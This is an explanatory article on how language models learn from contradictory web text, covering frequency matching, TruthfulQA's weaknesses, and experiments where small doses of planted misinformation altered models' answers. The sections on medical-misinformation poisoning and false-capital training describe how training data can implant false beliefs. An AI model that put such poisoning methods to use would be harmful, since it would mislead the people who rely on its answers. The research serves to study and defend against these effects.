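# Truth labels for language-model training data, and the limits of averaging conflicting sources

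## Why web text carries no truth labels

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers collect mostly from the web. The corpus mixes encyclopedia entries, news reports, advertisements, novels and forum arguments, which often contradict one another. For example, one page may give a painter's birthplace as Lyon and another as Geneva. Hardly any of this text has a truth label, which records someone's judgment of how accurate a publisher, page or single statement is. People who write for the web have little reason to add one, and the standard training method has no place for it.

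### What the training objective measures

That method is next-token prediction. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to lower the average loss over the T tokens of the corpus:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

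Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck." A model that gave the last word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on it, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so it is calculated the same way whether the sentence is true or false.

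OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts pretraining with ordinary machine learning, where a classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". Pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no statements marked as invalid. A model can still learn right answers, because most of the corpus is right on a great many points, and on those points the probabilities that lower the loss also favour the right answer.

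Even with labels, models would still make some mistakes. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. But a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example) can't be predicted from patterns, so a model whose training data includes it at most once can only guess or decline to answer. The technical paper behind the post, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that pretraining on an error-free corpus would still produce a model that makes errors.

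### How web text comes to conflict

Two pages can disagree without either author being careless or dishonest. A plain true-or-false mark suits some of these conflicts much better than others.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Difficulty for a truth label |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A health page warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Someone has to check it |
| Deliberate falsehood | A scam site invents a celebrity's endorsement of an investment | The page's makers designed it to look reliable |
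| Outdated fact | An article from 2015 names Angela Merkel as Germany's chancellor | The label needs a date |
| Fiction | Robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obey the Three Laws of Robotics | True in the story, false outside it |
| Satire | *The Onion* reports that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day | The falsehood is the joke, and readers are supposed to know |
| Quotation of a falsehood | A fact-checker repeats, in order to rebut it, the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | The quoted sentence is false and the document is accurate |
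| Honest disagreement | Two economists reach opposite findings on whether a minimum wage cost jobs | Nobody yet knows which label is right |

Deliberate falsehood keeps changing, because some of the people who publish it want models to learn it. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes state-backed influence campaigns, commercial content farms and financial fraud, all of which leave text for developers to collect. It also describes "data voids", topics with so little text that a handful of authoritative-looking pages can dominate. The amount of text on these topics is a poor guide to its accuracy. A milder problem occurs in medicine, where content that questions medical science tends to outperform content that supports it on social media, so it often takes up a disproportionate share of training data.

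### What a label can attach to

Rating a whole source, such as a website, takes the least work per word because one judgement covers everything it publishes, but the rating will be wrong for articles that are much better or worse than the rest of the site. Labelling each document takes little effort if a small model does the scoring, even over billions of pages, but the label won't identify a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate page. Labelling individual claims is the most exact option and takes the most work, since somebody must find evidence for each statement, and it can miss surrounding text that shows the statement is a quotation or part of a piece of fiction. Labelling a model's answers takes one judgement per answer and covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

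Checking claims is slow even on a small scale. For the 2022 paper *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues had two crowd workers and one of the paper's own authors compare each of 200 machine-written passages with Wikipedia. They then compared these human labels with an automatic measure of whether Wikipedia supported the passage. The author's labels correlated with that measure at 0.81, and the majority vote of all three people at only 0.47. The automatic measure can be wrong, but the most likely explanation is that the two crowd workers judged hastily and fairly often outvoted the more careful author.

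There is also the matter of what a label on a model answer judges. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, and honest if whatever it states is something it believes:

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

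A model that has learned the mirror superstition and repeats it may be honest, to the extent that it has beliefs, but it is not truthful. Truth labels concern truthfulness, which Evans and colleagues prefer as a standard because a checker only needs to compare the statement with the world, while there is no agreed way to tell what a model believes. They also see a loophole in enforcing honesty alone, because a system rewarded for both honesty and some convenient falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

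Someone must decide what is true, and every mechanism for deciding will make errors. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the process for censorship or propaganda. Perfect truthfulness is out of reach, so they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

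### Three meanings of averaging

Averaging contradictory pages is one possible response to a scarcity of truth labels. "Averaging" can refer to several operations that give different results. Suppose seventy pages give a painter's birthplace as Lyon and thirty give it as Geneva.

Next-token prediction averages sources by learning probabilities from how often each answer appears. In the ideal case, the model minimizes its loss on these pages by giving Lyon a probability of 0.7 and Geneva 0.3, which is called frequency matching. It will then answer Geneva in about three of every ten samples, even if Lyon is correct.

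A vote across sources counts pages, so it always returns Lyon and drops the minority answer. This is an improvement if the majority is right. But if sixty-nine of the seventy pages copied their information from one mistaken biography, the vote always returns that biography's mistake.

In blending, a person or a program writes one answer from the conflicting accounts. A good blend reports that most sources give Lyon and some give Geneva, but blending can also produce a life that no source records, such as a childhood in Geneva followed by a return to Lyon. With numbers, the blend may be a mean, which can be worse than picking a page at random. If half the pages give the painter's birth year as 1840 and half as 1860, and one of those dates is right, then the mean, 1850, is certainly wrong.

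So whether averaging can give a reliable answer depends on which of these operations someone means and on what caused the errors in the pages.

### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat what people wrongly believe. It contains 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested candidate questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them first.

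The test is based on the idea that a model can give a false answer for two reasons. The first is that it learned its training text too poorly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. The second is that it learned the text well, including the myths in it. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood given the training text. More parameters and more training should reduce errors of the first kind and, on this reasoning, increase imitative falsehoods.

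The most truthful model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Its answers were false yet informative 42% of the time, the combination most likely to mislead people. Within a family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 in the comparison replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 also presented fiction as fact, answering that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics.

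The mirror example also shows a weakness in the scoring. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and a small model could raise its score with empty answers. They therefore reported informativeness separately, and larger models did better on it. Their control questions are stronger evidence for imitation. Changing one to three words turned each myth question into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models were more truthful on these, so the phrasing of the myth questions does not explain their errors.

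Larger models got worse only on questions to which the web offers a popular wrong answer, not at facts in general. Lee and colleagues had models of different sizes continue a passage, then measured the share of names, places and other entities in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. That share fell from 63.69% at 126 million parameters to 33.3% at 530 billion.

That pattern had changed by January 2025, when *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models often scored highest and that the strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Even base models, which have had only pretraining, seemed to improve with size. They still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so the later stages of training evidently account for much of the improvement.

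In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 base models and found that reasoning and truthfulness trade off against each other below roughly 3.5 billion parameters and rise together above that size. This threshold is hard to reconcile with a 2021 result in which a model fifty times larger still did badly on truthfulness. But the threshold varies between model families, and Amin finds that data curation shifts it. A one-billion-parameter model from the Phi family, trained on curated text, matched the pattern of web-trained models ten times its size. The content of the corpus therefore seems to matter, as well as how much of it a model can absorb.

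TruthfulQA has become much less convincing as a measure of truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden, and the benchmark's creators replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer. They doubted that models had been exploiting the flaw, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version, where the trick doesn't work.

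The new version also has a flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. "No" occurs in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones, while "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Some of this imbalance is expected, because the correct response to a myth is often a denial.

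Differences in style between true and false statements matter for anyone who wants to train on truth labels. Namjoo and colleagues wrote new pairs of statements in which the false one had the negations and hedges and the true one was a bare assertion. A truth classifier built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA chose the true statement only 26.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Training on a pruned set without the most stylistically lopsided pairs raised this to 45.0%. The labels in the full set were mostly correct, but the classifier had largely learned style from them.

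Other defects have emerged as the test has aged. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points to evidence of contamination, meaning that the test's questions and answers have entered training text. The web may therefore now include the test's answers for these few hundred myths.

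In May 2026, the top TruthfulQA score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from the small open model Granite 3.3 8B, which suggests that the makers of the strongest models had stopped reporting their scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses newer tests of factuality instead. On one of them, hallucination rates across 26 leading models ranged from 22% to 94%.

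## What a model learns when its training text contradicts itself

When pages disagree about a painter's birthplace, a model gets its lowest training loss from frequency matching, as the formula for the loss shows.

### Deriving frequency matching

Suppose 1,000 pages contain the sentence "She was born in", and 700 of them continue with Lyon, which is correct, while 300 continue with Geneva. Let $q_k$ be the share of pages that give answer $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss at this point in the text is

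$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. Raising the probability of answer $k$ slightly reduces the loss at a rate of $q_k/p_k$. If that ratio were higher for Lyon than for Geneva, moving some probability from Geneva to Lyon would lower the loss. So at the minimum, the ratio is the same for every answer. Since the shares and the probabilities both add up to 1, the ratio must be 1, and $p_k = q_k$.

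The loss also splits into two parts, which shows how much a departure from the frequencies costs:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \log q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first part is the entropy of the answers, which depends only on the text. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. A model that gives Lyon a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, the minimum. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.9 it is 0.765. A model that gave Lyon, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.389, more than twice the minimum, because of its high loss on the 300 pages that name Geneva. Training therefore discourages high confidence in a correct answer when other pages in the corpus contradict it.

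Real models only approximate this result, partly because they store millions of facts in the same parameters. But it's the natural baseline for studying how contradictory text affects a model.

### From probabilities to answers

The model still has to turn its probabilities into an answer. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* describes two main strategies. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) calls the first greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step. The other is sampling, which draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. For a model that matches frequencies exactly and answers in a single token, the choice makes a large difference:

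| Pages with the true answer | Pages with false answers | Errors when sampling | Errors when picking the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300, all the same | 30% | 0% |
| 300 | 700, all the same | 70% | 100% |
| 400 | 600, split equally among ten answers | 60% | 0% |

Many systems also have a temperature setting, which can make sampling more like greedy decoding. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature helps only if the most likely answer is right. With $T = 0.5$, the error rate in the first row falls from 30% to about 16%, but in the second it rises from 70% to about 84%.

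The third row is the most encouraging because the likeliest answer is right even though 60% of the pages are wrong. Each false answer has only 6% of the mentions, against 40% for the true one. A true answer needs more mentions than the most common false answer, so it can be the likeliest with far less than half of the total. This favours the truth when people make unrelated mistakes. It doesn't help against a coherent error, a single false claim that many pages repeat. Copying between websites can turn a scattered mistake into a coherent one.

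Splitting false answers into several forms can also make a model look better at telling true from false than it is. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers a corpus in which half the answers are correct and the other half are divided equally among $N$ false forms. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false one $0.5/N$. If a researcher compares the correct answer with one false answer at a time, the correct one has the higher probability whenever $N$ is at least 2, even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov's remedy is to compare the correct answer's probability with the total for all the false ones, which matters for experiments that use equal numbers of true and false answers.

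Answers longer than one token add a complication, because greedy decoding fixes the first token before choosing the second. Suppose seven of the ten false birthplaces begin with "Saint". Together they have 42% of the mentions, more than Lyon's 40%, so the model writes "Saint" and can no longer give the right answer.

### Context changes which pages count

The 70% for Lyon is a share of all 1,000 pages, but a model predicts each token from the text before it, so its probabilities should match the share of answers in similar contexts. Suppose 600 of the pages are news articles, of which 540 say Lyon, and 400 are forum posts, of which 160 say Lyon, for the same total of 700. If the model can tell the two kinds of page apart, it should give Lyon a probability of 0.9 in a news article and 0.4 in a forum post. Greedy decoding would then answer correctly in one style and wrongly in the other.

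A question's wording can have a similar effect, though for somewhat different reasons. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four instruction-following models on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They took questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and added an unverified statement that some other source had chosen a particular wrong option. This could be enough to make the model switch. So a model's correct answer to one phrasing of a question is limited evidence of how it will answer another.

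Style also affects what a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two incompatible biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One version appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five texts in another style, such as a novel's. After further training on these texts, Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% with social media. Both versions appeared equally often, so frequency matching alone would favor neither. The model also gave correctly spelled biographies a higher probability than misspelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons, but newspapers and scientific reports came out nearly even.

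The simple example with news and forum pages doesn't fully explain this. If the model were just matching the style of the question to the style of the page, test sentences written like a novel should have favoured the novels' version. When Li and colleagues tried such sentences, the newspapers' version still won 64.8% of the comparisons.

The researchers suspected that the model preferred the newspaper version because, in earlier training, newspaper-style text had more often agreed with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they gave some of the people extra biographies in a neutral style. For each of these people, a fixed share of the extra texts agreed with the newspaper version and the rest with the novel version. They then measured the preference on other people, who had no extra biographies. The preference disappeared when the two styles had equal support, and reversed when support favoured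 novels by nine to one. Agreement on one set of facts had therefore changed which style the model favoured on another. This could help a model where accurate publishers share a recognisable style, but the model would equally favour a style whose errors happened to agree with the majority. The people were all fictional, and the experiment altered an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so the effect in ordinary pretraining could be larger or smaller.

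In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) examined how such a conflict appears inside a model. They continued training four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on one point. They also trained comparison models on the same people without the contradictions. They then extracted a provisional prediction from each layer, or stage of calculation, in each model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two versions became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, uncertainty kept falling towards 0 in the model trained on clean data, but rose towards 1 in the model trained with contradictions. If they measured uncertainty in bits, 1 is the value for an even choice between two answers, as frequency matching would predict.

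The other models showed the same pattern, which suggests that contradictory training leaves both answers in the model and that they compete late in the calculation. When Pham and colleagues copied internal activity from the clean version of a small Llama model into the conflicted one, they could switch its answer in up to 62% of the cases with invented people. The best result on a dataset of real-world facts was 43%, so real conflicts are evidently harder to isolate than conflicts between invented biographies.

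### Rare facts

Frequency also matters when no two pages disagree. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

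Questions about obscure things do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on questions that had few documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference. It barely changed on questions that had originally had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

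More text of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem, because the corpora Kandpal and colleagues examined covered much the same facts. The rank correlations between their document counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the trend implied that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people. This extrapolation from 2022 is a poor forecast for today's models, which differ in much more than size. But *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to generate training data for rare-fact questions, still describes models as prone to mixing up rare facts with popular ones.

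This mixing up can produce a false answer from a corpus that contains no false statements. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, imagine a corpus that states "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may learn the shortcut that shoes are red and ignore the brand. With 1,000 red sentences and one blue one, a model that ignores the brand can give "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 every time. Its loss on the blue sentence is about 6.9, but its average loss is only about 0.008, so learning the second brand's colour would barely reduce the average.

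Liu and colleagues call the result "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood". They attribute it mainly to how pretraining handles uneven data, and less to dirty data. In one example, they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of. The correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 most likely answers, with a probability of around $6 \times 10^{-33}$, so the model retained some trace of it but would never have given it.

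Their method, PretrainRL, tries to lower the popular wrong answers and raise the correct one:

1. Ask a pretrained model factual questions and collect several of its likeliest answers to each.
2. Remove the correct answers, and find the 20 wrong ones that come up most often for each type of question.
3. Pair each question's correct answer with five wrong answers drawn from that list.
4. Continue training with a combined loss. One part rewards the model for widening the gap between the correct answer and the wrong one, and the other is ordinary next-token prediction on the correct answer.

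The second part of the loss is necessary because a model can widen the gap by making the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one more likely. With the gap loss alone, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell from 13.05% to 9.67% accuracy on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects. Ordinary training on the correct answers alone instead raised its accuracy to 29.97%, and the full method raised it to 37.69%. The full method also raised the larger Qwen3-14B from 19.41% to 63.44%.

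These gains are large, but Liu and colleagues trained on the PopQA facts themselves, so the scores largely measure how well a model memorises supplied answers. In Qwen3-4B, about two-thirds of the improvement came from supplying the correct answers, and the rest came from also making popular wrong answers less likely. The method depends on knowing which answer is true, so it can't replace truth labels.

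Some other abilities declined. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in overall performance, but Qwen3-4B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.80% to 66.07%, which seems noticeable. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 83.62% to 80.97%, while its score on a harder mathematics test rose by nearly three points.

### How little false text can matter

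If little text supports a rare fact, a little false text should be enough to compete with it. In the best-known test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation. According to their figures for vaccines, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

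The share of false text within a topic matters more than its share of the whole corpus. If only ten million tokens of the corpus discussed a particular vaccine, one million false tokens would be a tenth of what the model read about it, even if they made up only 0.001% of the corpus. False text should therefore do less harm on a subject that many accurate pages cover.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used far more false text and asked what else changes when a model learns a false statement. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies on the same text with the true capitals. The models trained on false statements gave the false answers without a special phrase to prompt them. In direct comparisons,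 they chose the false capital over the true one in 95.8–100% of cases.

The models then played a game that depends on the same facts. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers, so any difference in the picks must come from the model's answers.

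| Model | Prefers the false capital when tested directly | Game picks the false capital: after true training → after false training | Game picks the true capital: after true training → after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
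| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the game can tolerate any single wrong answer, but it is also weaker on individual questions than in the direct test. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model leaned towards the false side 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27–29% after true training. This may be because the direct test resembles the false training sentences, while the game's questions differ enough that older knowledge still influences the answers.

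The false training did more harm than the rise in false capitals shows. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while false capitals rose by only 10.3, because a mixture of answers pointing to two cities can lead the rule to a third. Some facts also passed the direct test even though the model had changed a great deal. After a dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. On those facts, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token, nearly a tie. These facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training turned a correct pick into the false capital.

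### What happens after a correction

Training a model on the right answers does not always undo the effects of earlier training on wrong ones. Tian and Rizoiu took one model whose earlier training had replaced true capitals with false ones, and trained it on the true capitals. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so it would have passed an ordinary check of its facts. But in the game, it picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing one of the eight cards at random. A model that received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game.

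The corrected model went back to the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, but its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. Accuracy in the game after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, when the earlier training had added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Keeping true statements in the corpus may therefore matter a good deal even when it also contains false ones, though this comparison rests on three runs of a single model.

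Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on text in which these posts made up 1.76%, a model made the false claim in 15 of 36 answers to general prompts about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The false claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine.

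Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the original figure would have missed more than half of them. To find out whether the number or the wording was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts with every combination of the two. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but described the charges accurately never led to it. A fact-checker who looked only at the number would have approved the passages that produced the false claim.

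## When models favour true claims without labels

Frequency matching predicts that a model will be equally likely to give a true answer and a false one if both appear equally often in its training text. Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The first version of the paper reported that models of every size favoured the correct solutions. The revised version uses a stricter measure and reports a much smaller preference, which depends on the kind of error.

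### Scoring against every possible error

The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In one version of the corpus, a program put a random mistake in each wrong solution, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format and were equally common, so neither style nor frequency could explain a preference.

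The usual test compares the correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus, which flatters the model when errors can take several forms. Here, each problem had about 12 possible wrong solutions on average, so Krestnikov also compared the correct solution with all of them together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the probabilities of the $N$ possible wrong ones.

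A model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50%, however many forms the errors can take. The two measures gave very different results:

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats the one in the corpus | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
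| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors, and by nine points. Small models give some probability to solutions they have never seen, which lowers their share, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on similar problems with no wrong solutions had a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million parameters. On a second corpus, which did not pair a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

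When the errors were coherent, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false rules produced slightly shorter solutions, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7–49.3%.

Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give correct solutions a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36.1%. Coherent errors got the full benefit of being more common. A 3.5-million-parameter model favoured a false rule in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. These percentages can be compared directly because each problem has only one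 false solution.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half the training text was unaltered. In the other half, a program swapped names consistently, for example replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". These two swaps turn "Paris is the capital of France" into another true sentence, so the altered text was not entirely false. On new paragraphs, models favoured the original in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, showing no preference for the real names. When the program swapped names at random, models favoured the original about 70% of the time, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure because there are too many possible random swaps to add up.

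### Errors that follow a hidden pattern

An error can look random and still be predictable. In another experiment, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which table entry to add, a pattern that the model could learn. Krestnikov compared this with random errors, using the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers to calculate the share, and with a single false rule:

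| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share at 474 million | Share at 1.12 billion | Share at 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| From the last digit of a number in the problem | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The order of the conditions stayed the same up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share at 474 million parameters was about 49%. Models therefore seem less likely to favour the truth when the errors are predictable.

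But the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so a share of 43.4% does not mean that the model had switched to the false answers. The model may have been less confident in its arithmetic, since the corpora with random and patterned errors contained different problems. Krestnikov says the saved results can't distinguish these explanations.

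### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression. Correct mathematics follows a few compact rules, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so the truth should take up less of a model's limited capacity. If so, the model should favour the truth more strongly when the competing false rules are more complicated.

Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, as Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten, the correct solution's win rate against a single error rose from 47% to 90%, but its share of the whole set of solutions fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The second used one false rule with a table of numbers to remember. As the table grew from 1 to 64 numbers, the 86-million-parameter model's score for the correct solution against the error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but the correct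 solution's share of the whole set fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Both apparent gains came from the model spreading its probability over more errors.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system. The revised paper also drops the claims that coherent errors do better than chance and that the preference appears at every size. Compression remains a possible explanation, but these experiments didn't measure it.

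Models sometimes favour the correct solution even when the errors are coherent. The simplest rule in the second experiment was consistent, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% against it. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result. In another test, problems with coherent errors also included checks that depended on other kinds of mathematics. The correct solution then won 60.5% of comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov did not calculate the share for this test, but the result suggests that a false rule may do worse when it conflicts with other things the model has learned, as many real falsehoods do.

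These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the largest completed less than half a pass through their training text. Architecture may matter too, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design had a share of only 51.2% against random errors. Calculating the share requires a complete list of possible errors, which nobody can write for ordinary web pages.

### False statements in the same document

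Krestnikov's problems are separate, but a web page usually contains many claims, and the accuracy of one may help predict the accuracy of the next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to a claim on the same page that the Earth is flat. Ordinary next-token prediction would then reward the model for inferring that a text is unreliable.

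To look for this pattern, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled tens of thousands of events. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. Finding one false event is therefore weak evidence that another in the same article is false, raising the chance from about 2% to about 4%.

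The labels also measure accuracy imperfectly. They record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike never took place would count as "certainly false". The figures show that events that didn't happen cluster in the same articles, which is only indirect evidence that mistakes and lies cluster too.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy world to test whether co-occurrence alone can make a model distinguish true from false. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random from $m$ possible answers.

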